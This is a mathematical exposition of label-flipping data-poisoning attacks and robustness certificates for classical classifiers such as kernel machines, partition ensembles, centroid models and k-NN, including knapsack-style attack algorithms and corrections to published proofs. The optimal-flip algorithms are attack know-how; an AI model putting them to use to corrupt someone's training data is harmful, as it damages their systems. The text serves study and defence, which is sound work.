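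The same method applies to very wide neural networks. Two inputs are similar under a network's *neural tangent kernel* if small changes to the network's weights move its outputs for both in the same direction. An infinitely wide network trained with a support vector machine's loss makes the same predictions as a support vector machine with this kernel. If the network's narrowest layer has finite width w, its outputs differ from the support vector machine's by on the order of ln w/√w, with high probability, so the certificate is exact only in the limit of infinite width.

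Wide networks trained with a squared-error loss correspond instead to kernel regression, which predicts a weighted sum of the labels. The weights depend only on the features, so sorting finds the best flips without a limit on C, although computing the weights requires the similarities between all pairs of training points.

On CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues could still certify some correct predictions against 1,000 flips, which is 2 per cent of the training labels. Using cross-validation, they found that accuracy on clean data was competitive with a small C. The condition hardly mattered for their MNIST features, since it allowed values of C in the hundreds.

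### Partition ensembles

A *partition ensemble* splits the training data into separate parts, trains one classifier on each part and takes a majority vote, so one label flip can affect only one classifier. Levine and Feizi's 2021 certificate assumes that one flip is always enough to change a classifier's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues replace this assumption with the number of flips each classifier withstands.

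Suppose seven classifiers vote 5 to 2 between two labels. The attacker has to turn two of the five. Under the older assumption this takes two flips, so the certificate covers one flip. If the five classifiers take 3, 4, 6, 9 and 10 flips to turn, respectively, the smallest successful attack uses 3 + 4 = 7 flips, and the vote is safe against 6.

With more than two classes, the attacker has several options for each classifier. Moving a vote from the leader to the chosen rival narrows the gap between them by two. Moving it from the leader to a third class, or from a third class to the rival, narrows the gap by one. The attacker changes each classifier's vote in one of these ways or leaves it alone, aiming to close the whole gap with as few flips as possible. This is a version of the knapsack problem. The gap is a whole number no larger than the number of classifiers, N, so dynamic programming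 solves the problem in O(N²) steps for each rival class.

Better accounting also changed which ensembles looked robust. Mohgaonkar and colleagues used kernel regression with strong regularisation, which limits how closely the model fits individual labels. On CIFAR-10, they certified a median of 219 flips per correctly classified test image with 10 parts and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, the medians were 356 with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. With weak regularisation, more parts helped, because a few flips could change the prediction of even a classifier trained on a large part.

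A single model sometimes did better than any ensemble. In a test on the digits 1 and 7, unpartitioned kernel regression kept a certified accuracy of almost 80 per cent at a budget where the best ensemble's had fallen to zero. Certified accuracy is the share of test points that the model classifies correctly under every attack within the budget.

### Groups that flip as a block

Tavallali, Behzadan and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Poisoning Attacks and Defense for General Multi-Class Models*, attack whole groups of training points. They start from a classifier that summarises the data with a few artificial points, called centroids. Each centroid has the majority label of the training points closest to it, and a new point gets the label of its nearest centroid. If the attacker changes a group's majority label, the prediction changes for every point in the group.

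The attacker trains the centroids on clean data, keeps them fixed and decides which groups to turn. This is a knapsack problem in which a group's size is the number of flips needed to turn it and its value is the number of errors this adds. Tavallali and colleagues set each group's value equal to its size, which reduces the problem to subset sum, the special case of knapsack where the aim is to use as many of the allowed flips as possible. They choose the smallest groups first until the next one no longer fits, and mention dynamic programming, the table method, only as an alternative.

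Tavallali and colleagues also prove that the attack adds at most twice as many training errors as it uses flips. A direct count for two labels, not taken from their paper, gives the exact trade-off. If the majority in a group leads by D labels, reversing the majority takes ⌊D/2⌋ + 1 flips, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. This adds D errors, so each flip adds fewer than two errors on average. Tavallali and colleagues flip half the group plus one, which is more than a mixed group needs.

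An attacker who starts with the groups that need the fewest flips can fall well short of the best attack. Consider three groups of 5, 7 and 11 points, each with uniform labels, which take 3, 4 and 6 flips to turn. With a budget of 10 flips, this attacker turns the two smaller groups, corrupts 12 points and has three flips left, too few to turn the third group. Turning the two larger groups uses all ten flips and corrupts 18 points.

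Dynamic programming always finds the best choice. Let B(j, b) be the largest number of errors the attacker can add using only the first j groups and at most b flips. If group j costs cⱼ flips and adds vⱼ errors, then

B(j, b) = max { B(j − 1, b), B(j − 1, b − cⱼ) + vⱼ },

where the second option is available only if cⱼ ≤ b. In the example, the attacker can leave the third group alone and add 12 errors, or spend six flips on it and use the other four on the best of the first two groups, for 11 + 7 = 18.

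The table has one row per group and one column for each budget from 0 to m. Since m never needs to exceed the number of training points n, the table has at most about n² entries. Knapsack is NP-hard in general because its sizes can be huge. A capacity of 10³⁰ takes only 31 digits to write down but would need 10³⁰ columns. Flip counts cannot be this large relative to the input, because each flip changes the label of a training point that is already in the input.

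### Arbitrary costs and the knapsack FPTAS

Some labels may be more expensive to change than others, for instance if the attacker has to bribe the people who supply them. The budget is then a sum of money, and the table can no longer have one column for each possible amount. An exact method still exists if damage is a count of points. The attacker uses a column for each number of errors from 0 to n instead, and records the lowest cost of reaching that number.

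Both tables can become too large if the evaluated points also have arbitrary weights, such as the money lost when a classifier approves a fraudulent payment. Even the attack on k = 1 is then NP-hard. The proof, which again is not from a published paper, turns each knapsack item into a training point with one correctly classified test point beside it. Flipping the training label uses budget equal to the item's size, and the test point's weight is the item's value. The most damaging set of flips within the budget corresponds to the most valuable set of items that fits in the knapsack.

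For such weights, the knapsack FPTAS described earlier gives a nearly optimal attack. It first leaves out any group that would exceed the attacker's corruption limit if turned alone. Let V be the largest value among the g remaining groups. Dividing every value by K = εV/g and rounding down loses at most a fraction ε of the optimum, and the second kind of table solves the rounded problem exactly. No rounded value exceeds g/ε, so the table needs at most about g²/ε columns and g³/ε entries. For 50 groups and ε = 0.05, that is 2.5 million entries, compared with about 10¹⁵ possible selections. The guarantee applies to the damage the attack adds, so errors present before the attack do not weaken it.

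### When flips conflict or the learner changes

The problem is harder when targets need several flips each and share only some of them. Suppose a second test point depends on the same five training points as in the kernel example, with contributions of −1, 2, 5, 6 and 4 instead of 6, 5, 4, 2 and −1. Both sums are 16. Flipping points 1 and 2 changes the first prediction, and flipping points 3 and 4 changes the second. No pair of flips changes both, but flipping points 2, 3 and 4 does. Sorting the training points for one target therefore doesn't give the right order for both. The same conflict arises in k-NN with k of 3 or more when neighbourhoods partly overlap.

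Certificates for single points therefore give only an upper limit on the damage to a whole test set. Jia and colleagues derive a tighter joint limit for a classifier in which every training point within a fixed distance votes. They could not extend it to k-NN, where an inserted point can push an old neighbour out of the vote.

Exact methods can also fail because flips change the model being learned. If C is too large for the equal-weights result, flipping one label can change the weights of all the others, and linear classifiers in general respond similarly. Tavallali and colleagues therefore keep their centroids fixed, and they describe the attack as NP-hard when the model moves its centroids after the flips.

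Even k-NN adapts if its user chooses k by cross-validation, which predicts each part of the training data from the other parts and keeps the k with the fewest errors. Suppose the five nearest neighbours vote 4 to 1 for A, but the next four all have label B. With k = 9, B wins 5 to 4. If one flip far from the test point makes cross-validation choose k = 9 instead of k = 5, that flip alone changes the prediction, although the margin rule gives a minimum of two.

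Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*, call this indirect influence and reject certificates based only on the neighbours' votes as unsound when k is chosen this way. They study whether removing possibly poisoned points, rather than changing labels, could alter a prediction. Their method first tries to prove quickly that the prediction is safe. If that fails, it searches a reduced set of candidate removals for a counterexample. With up to 150 poisoned points in CIFAR-10, it settled every test case, while Jia and colleagues' method settled 10 per cent.

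## Cutting the data into cells

When k is 3 or more, neighbourhoods overlap, and sorting no longer finds the best flips against k-NN. Ihara Centurion and colleagues instead cut the data into cells small enough to search exhaustively. They place the cuts at random to try to limit the number of boundary points, which are points with neighbours in other cells.

### A random grid

Suppose first that the data lie on a line. We cut the line every Δ units, placing the first cut uniformly at random between 0 and Δ. A cut separates two points at distance t < Δ with probability t/Δ. Points more than Δ apart always end up in different cells.

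In the nine-point example, each triple is 2 units long. With Δ = 10, a cut splits a given triple with probability 2/10, and all three of its points then become boundary points. Each of the nine points is therefore a boundary point with probability 0.2, so the expected number of boundary points is 1.8. The actual number is always zero or nine, because the triples are exactly 10 units apart and the cuts split either all of them or none. The average is still 1.8 because expected values add up even when the events depend on one another.

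With d features, a grid of cubes works the same way, but less well as d grows. Let Δ now be the diameter of a cell, the largest distance between two of its points. A cube of diameter Δ has sides of length Δ/√d. If two points are a distance t apart, the differences between their coordinates add up to at most √d·t, and each unit of difference adds at most √d/Δ to the chance that the grid separates them. That chance is therefore at most d·t/Δ.

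With more than four features, balls give a better bound than cubes. *Extending Lipschitz functions via random metric partitions* (Lee and Naor, 2005) builds a partition by dropping balls of radius Δ/2 at random places, one after another. Each ball's cell is the set of points it covers that no earlier ball covered. Two points x and y end up in different cells only if the first ball to cover either of them does not cover the other. The centre of that ball is equally likely to be anywhere within Δ/2 of x or y, and the ball separates the two points if its centre is within Δ/2 of only one of them. The probability of this is at most 2√d·t/Δ, which is small when x and y are close together because the regions around them overlap almost completely.

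In all three cases, the partition separates two points with probability at most β·t/Δ, where β is 1 for the line, d for the cubes and 2√d for the balls. With 100 features, β is 100 for cubes and 20 for balls. Ihara Centurion and colleagues use the bound β = O(√d) from a 1998 paper by Charikar and colleagues.

### Why one cell size is not enough

A single cell size fails when some regions of the data are much denser than others. For example, 1,000 points might lie on a line in two distant rows of 500, one with gaps of 1 and the other with gaps of 1,000. If k = 3 and each point counts as one of its own neighbours, a point's other two neighbours are the points on either side of it, except at the ends of the rows. Keeping a point in the same cell as its neighbours therefore requires an uncut stretch of 2 units in the dense row and 2,000 in the sparse row.

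Δ has to be 40 for a point in the dense row to be a boundary point with probability 5 per cent. But cells of that length put each of the sparse row's 500 points in a cell of its own, so all 500 are boundary points. Δ has to be 40,000 to get the same probability in the sparse row. With cells that long, the dense row usually falls into a single cell, because it is only 499 units long. An exhaustive search of that cell has to try 2⁵⁰⁰ sets of flips, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰. Using cells of length 40 for the dense row and 40,000 for the sparse row would put about 40 points in each cell.

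### The distance to the k-th neighbour

The scheme chooses a cell size for each region using γ(p), the distance from p to its k-th nearest neighbour. This distance is small where the data are dense and large where they are sparse. In the nine-point example, γ is 1 for the point at 1 and 2 for the points at 0 and 2.

Points that are close together should get similar cell sizes, or they will often end up in different cells. The function γ allows this because it is *1-Lipschitz*, which means that between any two points it changes by no more than the distance between them:

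|γ(p) − γ(q)| ≤ ‖p − q‖.

This follows from the triangle inequality. The ball of radius γ(q) around q contains the k nearest neighbours of q, and each of them is at most ‖p − q‖ + γ(q) away from p. So γ(p) ≤ ‖p − q‖ + γ(q). Swapping p and q gives γ(q) ≤ ‖p − q‖ + γ(p).

### Joining partitions of different scales

The idea of letting the cell size vary from place to place comes from Lee and Naor, who used it in geometry to extend a function from part of a space to the whole space without making it much steeper. Their cells have diameters of up to 2ⁿ for different whole numbers n, with small cells near the region where the function is known and larger ones further away. They blend neighbouring scales using smooth weights.

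*On the Geometry of Graphs with a Forbidden Minor* (Lee and Sidiropoulos, 2009) describes a version that assigns each point to a single scale, with a random offset. The scale depends on the point's distance to a fixed set, whereas the k-NN scheme, which Sidiropoulos co-authored, uses the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour.

The k-NN scheme has two parameters, B and C, which set the size of the cells and the ratio between successive scales. It builds the partition as follows.

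1. For each whole number i that is needed, draw a random partition Pᵢ with cells of diameter at most Cⁱ.
2. Draw one random offset α, uniformly between 0 and 1, for the whole data set.
3. Give each point p the target size r(p) = B·γ(p) and the level ⌈α + log_C r(p)⌉.
4. Put two points in the same final cell if they have the same level i and lie in the same cell of Pᵢ.

Suppose that B = 40, C = 2 and α = 0.5 for the two rows above. In the dense row, γ is 1 except at the ends, so r is 40 and log₂ 40 is about 5.3. Adding 0.5 and rounding up gives level 6, with cells of length 2⁶ = 64. In the sparse row, r is 40,000, which gives level 16 and cells of length 65,536. Cells in both rows hold about 65 points each.

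The random offset α varies the thresholds between levels, so two close neighbours only occasionally end up at different levels. Without it, neighbours with r just below and just above a power of C would be separated every time.

The construction works only if γ is positive. If k or more data points are identical, γ is zero there and the logarithm is undefined.

### Cell diameter and separation probability

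The partition comes with two guarantees. One limits the diameter of every cell, and the other limits the probability of separating two points.

The bound on the diameter holds for every random draw. Rounding up adds less than 1, and α is at most 1, so the level of p is at most 2 + log_C r(p). A cell at level i has diameter at most Cⁱ, so the cell that contains p has diameter at most

C^(2 + log_C r(p)) = r(p)·C².

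For the separation probability, let p and q be two points a distance t apart, named so that r(p) ≤ r(q). They can end up in different cells because they are at different levels, or because they are at the same level and that level's partition separates them.

The chance of different levels is the random grid on a line again, this time on a logarithmic scale with a cut at every whole number. On that scale, the points are log_C (r(q)/r(p)) apart, so they are at different levels with at most that probability. Since γ is 1-Lipschitz and r is B times γ, r(q) is at most r(p) + Bt. Writing log for the logarithm to base 2,

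log_C (r(q)/r(p)) ≤ log(1 + Bt/r(p)) / log C ≤ (2B/log C)·t/r(p).

The last step uses the fact that log(1 + x) is at most 2x for any x ≥ 0.

If both points are at level i, then Cⁱ is at least r(p), because neither the offset nor the rounding can lower the level. The partition Pᵢ separates them with probability at most β·t/Cⁱ, which is at most β·t/r(p). Adding the two probabilities gives

Pr(p and q in different cells) ≤ (2B/log C + β)·t/r(p).

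A large B makes the cells large compared with the distances between neighbours, and a large C makes it rare for nearby points to be at different levels. Ihara Centurion and colleagues choose B = 2kβ/ε and C = 2^(4k/ε). Then log C is 4k/ε and 2B/log C is exactly β, so the sum in brackets is 2β. Since r(p) = (2kβ/ε)·γ(p), the bound becomes

Pr(p and q in different cells) ≤ 2β·t / ((2kβ/ε)·γ(p)) = ε·t/(k·γ(p)).

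If the k nearest neighbours of p are at distances t₁ to tₖ, none of which exceeds γ(p), adding the k probabilities gives

Pr(p is a boundary point) ≤ ε·(t₁ + … + tₖ)/(k·γ(p)) ≤ ε.

Ihara Centurion and colleagues apply this to all n points and conclude that the expected number of boundary points is at most εn. For a separate test set, they measure γ to the k-th nearest training point and get the same bound for each test point.

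### Neighbours in denser regions

Both the 2023 preprint and the journal version have a gap in the step from one pair of points to k neighbours. For the separation bound, Ihara Centurion and colleagues assume "without loss of generality" that r(p) ≤ r(q), but the bound is not symmetric, since it contains r(p) and not r(q). Their proof establishes the bound only with the smaller of the two values in the denominator, which is how Lee and Sidiropoulos state their version. However, when Ihara Centurion and colleagues add up the probabilities, they use γ(p) for every neighbour, including neighbours with a smaller γ.

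The rest of this analysis, including the examples and the corrected bound, does not come from a published paper. Suppose a point p is isolated and its nearest neighbour q lies in a very dense cluster. The cell containing q has diameter at most r(q)·C². If p is further than that from q, the two points are always in different cells, although under the stated bound the probability of this is at most ε/k.

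This can happen to almost every point in a data set. With k = 3 and ε = 0.1 on a line (where β = 1), B is 60, C is 2¹²⁰, and B·C² is about 10⁷⁴. Suppose the points are at M, M², M³ and so on, with M = 10⁷⁵. From the fourth point onwards, each point's three nearest neighbours are itself and the two points before it. The previous point's γ is smaller than that point's position, so its cell is far too small to reach the next point. All but the first three points are boundary points in every random draw, so a bound of 0.1n on their expected number is false.

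No real data set looks like this. The fifth point is already too large for a standard double-precision number. Exact duplicates are a more realistic problem. Suppose the data consist of distant groups, each with three identical points and a fourth point one unit away, and k is again 3. The identical points have γ = 0, so the scheme can at best give them a cell of diameter zero, which excludes the fourth point. The fourth point's other two neighbours are identical points, so the fourth point in every group, a quarter of the data, is always a boundary point.

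When the density varies less, a more careful calculation gives a usable bound. Let F be a number such that no neighbour of p has a γ smaller than γ(p)/F. No neighbour has a γ larger than 2γ(p) either, because γ is 1-Lipschitz and every neighbour is within γ(p) of p. The γ values of p and its neighbours therefore differ by a factor of at most 2F, and the probability that these points are not all at the same level is at most

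log_C (2F) = ε·log(2F)/(4k).

This covers all k neighbours at once, so there is no need to add up a separate probability for each. If they are all at the same level i, then Cⁱ is at least r(p), and the partition for that level separates p from a given neighbour with probability at most β·γ(p)/r(p) = ε/(2k). Over k neighbours, this adds up to at most ε/2. Altogether,

Pr(p is a boundary point) ≤ ε·(1/2 + log(2F)/(4k)).

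The right-hand side is at most ε if F is at most 2^(2k − 1), which is 32 for k = 3 and 512 for k = 5. The published bound therefore holds for any point whose γ is at most that many times the γ of each of its neighbours. In the nine-point example, the largest drop in γ is from 2 to 1.

The bound grows slowly as F increases. With k = 3 and F equal to a million, it is about 2.25ε. An attacker who knows a limit on F can compensate by running the scheme with a smaller ε, though this makes the cells larger. Using a smaller ε also works in the example with duplicates, once the identical points are moved about a millionth of a unit apart.

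So the expected number of boundary points is at most εn if γ never drops too sharply between a point and its neighbours. Without a condition like this, the published proof does not establish the k-NN scheme's additive guarantee. The condition may matter more with a separate test set, because a test point's neighbours can all lie in a dense cluster of training points far from it.

### How many points a cell can hold

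The exhaustive search also needs a limit on the number of points in a cell. The bound on the diameter provides one, because a cell can be large only where its points are far apart. Let

h = B·C² = (2kβ/ε)·2^(8k/ε),

so that a cell's diameter is at most h·γ(p) for every point p in it. In their preprint, Ihara Centurion and colleagues left the factor 2k/ε out of this bound, and the journal version includes it.

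Let g be the smallest γ of any point in the cell. Fewer than k data points can lie within g/2 of a point p in the cell, because the k-th nearest data point to p is at least g away. We still need to count how many balls of radius g/2, centred on points in the cell, are enough to cover it.

Choose points from the cell one at a time, each more than g/2 away from all those already chosen, until no more can be added. Every point in the cell is then within g/2 of a chosen one, so the balls of radius g/2 around the chosen points cover the cell. Balls of radius g/4 around the same points do not overlap, and all of them fit inside a single ball of radius hg + g/4. Comparing volumes shows that there are at most (4h + 1)^d of them. Each of the covering balls contains fewer than k data points, so

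number of points in a cell ≤ k·(4h + 1)^d.

Ihara Centurion and colleagues use a similar covering argument to limit the number of points in a cell to k·h^(d + O(1)). The limit does not depend on n, so doubling the data may double the number of cells but does not raise the limit. The factor 2^(8k/ε) in h contributes 2^(8dk/ε) to the limit, so the dimension, the number of neighbours and 1/ε are multiplied together in the exponent. Even with two features, k = 3 and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 10¹⁵⁰ points, which matters for the scheme's running time.

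Data can be less difficult than its number of features suggests, because the covering argument needs only a limit on how many small balls cover a large one. Lee and Naor use the *doubling constant* λ, the smallest number such that λ balls of half the radius can cover any ball. A flat plane has a λ of 7, even if it lies in a space with 1,000 features, because covering a disc takes seven discs of half its radius. Lee and Naor also construct single-scale partitions whose β is at most proportional to log λ.

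These results can be combined with the k-NN partition, although this extension does not come from a published paper. Halving the radius ⌈log(4h)⌉ times replaces a ball that contains the whole cell with smaller balls of radius at most g/4. Any two data points in such a smaller ball are at most g/2 apart, so if the ball contains a point from the cell, it contains fewer than k data points. The cell therefore holds at most k·λ^⌈log(4h)⌉ points, where h is now computed with the β derived from λ. For data on a plane, this bound is the same whether the points have two features or 1,000.

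## Choosing flips cell by cell

After cutting the data into cells, the k-NN scheme of Ihara Centurion and colleagues searches each cell exhaustively for the best labels to flip, once for every number of flips the cell might receive. It then works out how to divide the budget of m flips among the cells.

### Searching the cells and sharing the budget

An *interior point* is a point that is not a boundary point. The version of the algorithm below counts only corrupted interior points, because flips outside an interior point's cell cannot change its prediction.

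For each cell C and each subset of its points, the algorithm flips the labels in the subset and counts the interior points of C whose predicted label now differs from their original label. Let best(C, i) be the largest count that at most i flips in C can produce. The algorithm stores this number for every i from 0 to m, together with a set of flips that produces it. The definition allows fewer than i flips because an extra flip can reduce corruption when labels are mixed.

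Now number the cells C₁ to C_q, and let A(i, j) be the largest number of interior points in the first i cells that at most j flips can corrupt. With no cells there is nothing to corrupt, so A(0, j) = 0. After that,

A(i, j) = max { A(i − 1, t) + best(Cᵢ, j − t) }, where t runs from 0 to j.

Here t flips go to the earlier cells and the other j − t go to cell i. This is like the knapsack table for groups that flip as a block, except that a cell can use any number of flips instead of all or none. The last entry, A(q, m), is the best result for the whole budget. Tracing back through the choices of t gives the number of flips for each cell, and the union of the stored sets is an m-poison.

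In both the preprint and the journal version, t runs from 1 to j instead, so at least one flip always goes to the earlier cells. The first cell has no earlier cells, so this flip is wasted, and the printed formula gives the best attack with only m − 1 flips. Ihara Centurion and colleagues also set A(i, 0) to zero, which is correct only if the classifier makes no mistakes before the attack. Both problems disappear if t starts at 0 and best(C, 0) counts the interior points that are already misclassified.

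### Six flips on the nine-point line

In the nine-point example, with points at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11, 12, 20, 21 and 22 and k = 3, suppose the attacker has six flips and uses a plain grid with a cut every 6.5 units.

If the cuts fall at 3, 9.5, 16 and 22.5, each triple has a cell to itself and there are no boundary points. Each cell has eight subsets. Turning a triple takes two flips, so best(C, i) is 0, 0, 3 and 3 for i from 0 to 3. The dynamic program fills in this table:

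| Flips (j) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cell | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| First two cells | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| All three cells | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 9 |

The final entry, 9, comes from t = 4, with four flips in the first two cells and two in the third. The algorithm has checked 24 subsets, while the nine points together have 512. If t started at 1, the final entry would be 6.

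Moving the grid two units to the right puts one cut at 11.5. The cells are now {0, 1, 2}, {10, 11}, {12} and {20, 21, 22}. This cut makes all three middle points boundary points, so the two middle cells have no interior points. The last row of the table becomes 0, 0, 3, 3, 6, 6, 6. The algorithm corrupts six points with four flips and leaves the other two unused. It falls short of OPT by three, the number of boundary points.

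The attacker could use the two spare flips on the points at 10 and 11, which would corrupt the middle triple as well. The guarantee does not depend on this step, but an attacker can try spare flips near boundary points and keep them if the total corruption rises.

### The additive guarantee

The following proof works for any partition and uses randomness only at the end. Let D be the last entry of the table, B the number of boundary points, and Y the poison the algorithm returns.

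1. The prediction for an interior point depends only on labels in its own cell. For any poison, the number of corrupted interior points is therefore the sum of separate counts, one for each cell.
2. The search finds the best count in each cell for every number of flips, and the dynamic program tries every way of dividing the budget. D is therefore the largest number of interior points that any m-poison corrupts.
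3. An optimal poison corrupts OPT points, of which at most B are boundary points. It corrupts at least OPT − B interior points, so D ≥ OPT − B.
4. Y corrupts D interior points and possibly some boundary points too, so its corruption is at least D.

Since no m-poison corrupts more than OPT points, these steps combine to

D ≤ corruption of Y ≤ OPT ≤ D + B.

The loss is thus at most B in every draw. If the expected number of boundary points is at most εn, taking averages gives the published guarantee:

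E(corruption of Y) ≥ OPT − E(B) ≥ OPT − εn.

As the previous section explained, the bound on E(B) needs a condition on how sharply the data's density drops between a point and its neighbours. The inequality OPT ≤ D + B holds without this condition.

The printed proof has the same structure but is imprecise in two places. It equates the set of non-boundary points with the union of all the cells, although that union is the whole data set. It also treats the neighbours of a non-boundary point as non-boundary points, when they only have to lie in the same cell. Neither slip affects the result as long as the search counts only non-boundary points but may flip any label in the cell, including those of boundary points.

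The guarantee would be weaker if the search counted boundary points, with each taking its votes only from the points in its own cell. The table could then include up to B points that are not corrupted in the full data and miss up to B points that an optimal poison corrupts, so the proven bound on the loss would be 2B instead of B.

### A loss in proportion to the damage

For small budgets, a loss of εn can exceed the most damage the attacker could do. Suppose 100,000 distinct points lie in a plane, k is 3, each point counts as its own neighbour and the classifier makes no mistakes before the attack. An attacker with ten flips can corrupt at most 130 points, because each label affects the classification of at most 13. With ε = 0.05, the additive guarantee allows an expected loss of 5,000 points.

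The figure of 13 follows from a geometric argument. Six sectors of 60 degrees cover the plane around a point p. Let q be the point furthest from p among those in one sector that have p among their k nearest neighbours. All of these points, including q itself, are closer to q than p is, so there can be at most k − 1 of them. Otherwise p would not be among the k nearest neighbours of q. Six sectors and p itself give at most 6(k − 1) + 1 points, which is 13 for k = 3.

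The same algorithm also has a multiplicative guarantee. This derivation does not come from a published paper on label flipping. Choose an optimal poison Z before drawing the partition, and let K be the set of OPT points that Z corrupts. The attacker does not know K, but K depends only on the data and not on the random cuts. If each point is a boundary point with probability at most ε, the expected number of boundary points in K is therefore at most ε·OPT. The remaining points of K are interior points, and Z corrupts all of them. Since D is at least as large as the number of interior points that Z corrupts,

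E(corruption of Y) ≥ E(D) ≥ OPT − ε·OPT = (1 − ε)·OPT.

In the example with ten flips, the bound on the expected loss falls from 5,000 points to 6.5. The algorithm and its running time are unchanged. The bound improves because the proof now counts a boundary point as a loss only if the optimal poison would have corrupted it.

The multiplicative guarantee depends more heavily on the density condition. If the bound on the probability fails for 1 per cent of the points, the additive guarantee loses at most a further 0.01n, because it averages over all the data. But with a small budget, the points in K could all belong to that 1 per cent, and the multiplicative guarantee would fail completely.

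Graph theorists use the same argument for other problems. They call a random set of vertices *ε-thin* if it contains each vertex with probability at most ε. Dvořák and Sereni (2019), in *On fractional fragility rates of graph classes*, assign fixed weights to the vertices and point out that a thin set contains, on average, at most a fraction ε of the total weight. In the k-NN problem, the thin set is the set of boundary points, and the weights are 1 for points in K and 0 for all others. Dvořák (2017), in *On classes of graphs with strongly sublinear separators*, explains that this helps in designing algorithms because a thin set is likely to contain only a small part of an optimal solution, and an algorithm can often recover most of the rest efficiently after removing the set.

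In some graph problems, as in k-NN, separate pieces still affect one another after the cut. Dvořák and Lahiri (2021), in *Approximation schemes for bounded distance problems on fractionally treewidth-fragile graphs*, consider problems such as choosing as many vertices as possible with every pair at least a given distance apart. Removing vertices can also remove short paths, so two vertices may be far enough apart in what remains but too close in the original graph. They therefore enlarge the removed set and choose only vertices outside it. Leaving boundary points out of the count has the same effect for k-NN, where a point in one cell can depend on labels outside it.

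Their method and the argument above apply only to maximisation problems. In the fewest-flips form, a poison that falls slightly short of the goal fails, and closing the gap may take many more flips.

### Cells for data with sharp changes in density

Results on graph separators suggest a way to avoid the density condition. A *separator* is a small set of vertices whose removal leaves only pieces with at most two thirds of the original vertices. Suppose the data points are distinct and each is joined to its k nearest neighbours. *A Simple Proof of the Existence of a Planar Separator* (2011) includes a proof that this graph has a separator of size O(k^(1/d)·n^(1−1/d)), which is O(√(kn)) in the plane. For fixed k and d, the sector argument above, with cones replacing sectors in higher dimensions, also bounds the number of edges at each vertex.

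Dvořák and Sereni quote a theorem for graphs in which the number of edges at each vertex is bounded and all subgraphs have small separators. For every whole number a, there is a way to choose a random set of vertices in such a graph so that each vertex is in the set with probability at most 1/a and removing the set leaves only pieces of bounded size. The bound depends on a but not on n.

Applying this to label flips gives a guarantee for any data set of distinct points. This step does not come from a published paper. The k-NN graph meets the condition on subgraphs because its separators come from balls around the points, and leaving out some of the balls cannot make the others overlap more. We use the pieces as cells and give each removed point its own cell. If neither a point nor any of its k nearest neighbours is removed, the edges between them keep them in the same piece, so the point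 is an interior point. Each point is therefore a boundary point with probability at most (k + 1)/a. If a is at least (k + 1)/ε, this probability is at most ε for every point, however sharply the density changes. Both the additive and the multiplicative guarantee follow.

The pieces may be far too large to search exhaustively, though. Dvořák and Sereni call the proof's bound on their size very bad. The theorem also proves only that a suitable random set exists. Dvořák and Lahiri cite a version that runs in polynomial time, but its pieces can be large. These pieces have bounded *treewidth*, meaning they resemble trees closely enough for dynamic programming to work. An attacker using this version would have to replace the exhaustive search with a dynamic program that works along the tree.

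### An upper limit from every run

A defender cannot use a guarantee about the average to determine how far one particular result is from OPT. But once the partition is known, the defender can easily count the boundary points, and the inequality OPT ≤ D + B then gives a guaranteed upper limit on OPT. Using this inequality as a certificate is also a derivation made here, not a result from a published paper.

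For example, suppose the data have 1,000 points, the table's last entry is 110, the poison corrupts 114 points in the full data, and there are 30 boundary points. Then OPT is between 114 and 140. Further runs can narrow the range, because the defender can keep the largest corruption and the smallest D + B even if they come from different runs. The limit also holds for partitions drawn by hand. If the data fall into small, well-separated groups, a defender can use those groups as cells and may have no boundary points.

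The expected number of boundary points in K is at most ε·OPT, but nobody knows which points are in K, so the defender has to count every boundary point and does not get a multiplicative version of this limit. The defender can still leave out any boundary point that the classifier gets right and whose prediction takes more than m flips to change, because no m-poison corrupts it. This could exclude many points when the budget is small and k = 5,000, as in the experiments of Jia and colleagues. When k = 3, it helps only if m is 0 or 1, because two flips are always enough to reverse a vote of three.

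When a cell C is too large to search, the defender can replace best(C, i) with the number of interior points in C that are already misclassified or could each be corrupted by i flips aimed at that point alone. This number is never less than best(C, i), so the last entry of the table plus B is still an upper limit on OPT, though D is no longer the result of an actual attack.

Such limits improve on certificates that treat each test point separately. In the nine-point example with two flips, the attacker can change any single prediction, so separate certificates guarantee nothing. With a cell for each triple, D is 3 and B is 0, so at least six of the nine predictions must stay unchanged. With the cut at 11.5, B is 3 and the guarantee drops to three of the nine.

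Jia and colleagues derived a joint certificate for radius-based voting that works with groups of test points whose predicted labels are all different, so with two classes a group can contain at most two points. Joint certification raised certified accuracy on handwritten digits by 15.1 per cent when the attacker could poison 1,000 training examples. They could not extend the certificate to k-NN because insertions can change a test point's neighbours. Label flips leave the neighbours unchanged, so the cell method can certify k-NN predictions jointly, though only against flips.

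The last row of the table contains D for every budget up to m, so a single run also gives a range for the robustness r when the goal is to corrupt at least t points. If D + B is below t for some budget, r is larger than that budget. If D is at least t, r is at most that budget. With the cut at 11.5 and a goal of six corrupted points, D + B is 3 for one flip, so r is at least 2, and D is 6 for four flips, so r is at most 4. The true value is 4.

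### Separate training and test sets

An attacker usually wants to cause errors on new data rather than on the training set. Ihara Centurion and colleagues adapt the algorithm to this case, where the attacker flips only training labels and corruption is measured only on test points. They prove that the expected corruption is at least OPT − ε·n_test, where n_test is the number of test points and OPT is the largest number of them that m training-label flips can corrupt.

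Now γ(p) is the distance from p to its k-th nearest training point, and a test point is an interior point if its k nearest training points all lie in its cell. In each cell, the algorithm tries every subset of the training points and counts the corrupted interior test points. The dynamic program and the proof stay the same, except that B now counts only the boundary points in the test set.

The partition has to cover both the training set and the test set. Ihara Centurion and colleagues describe it as a partition of the training set, which would leave the test points without cells. However, the separation bound in their preprint applies to any two points in space, and the proof requires it for pairs of one test point and one training point. Drawing the grids or balls over a region that contains all the data solves this. Since γ is defined everywhere, each test point gets a target size and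 a level in the same way as a training point.

The limit on the number of points in a cell then applies to training points only. A cell may contain any number of test points, for example if thousands are nearly identical. More test points make counting slower but add no sets of flips to the search. A cell with no training points needs no search, because every test point in it is a boundary point.

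The multiplicative guarantee also carries over, with K as the set of test points that an optimal poison corrupts. If the test points have different weights, the search adds up the weights instead of counting points, and the expected loss is at most a fraction ε of the weight that an optimal poison corrupts. The table still works because its columns represent numbers of flips, not weights.

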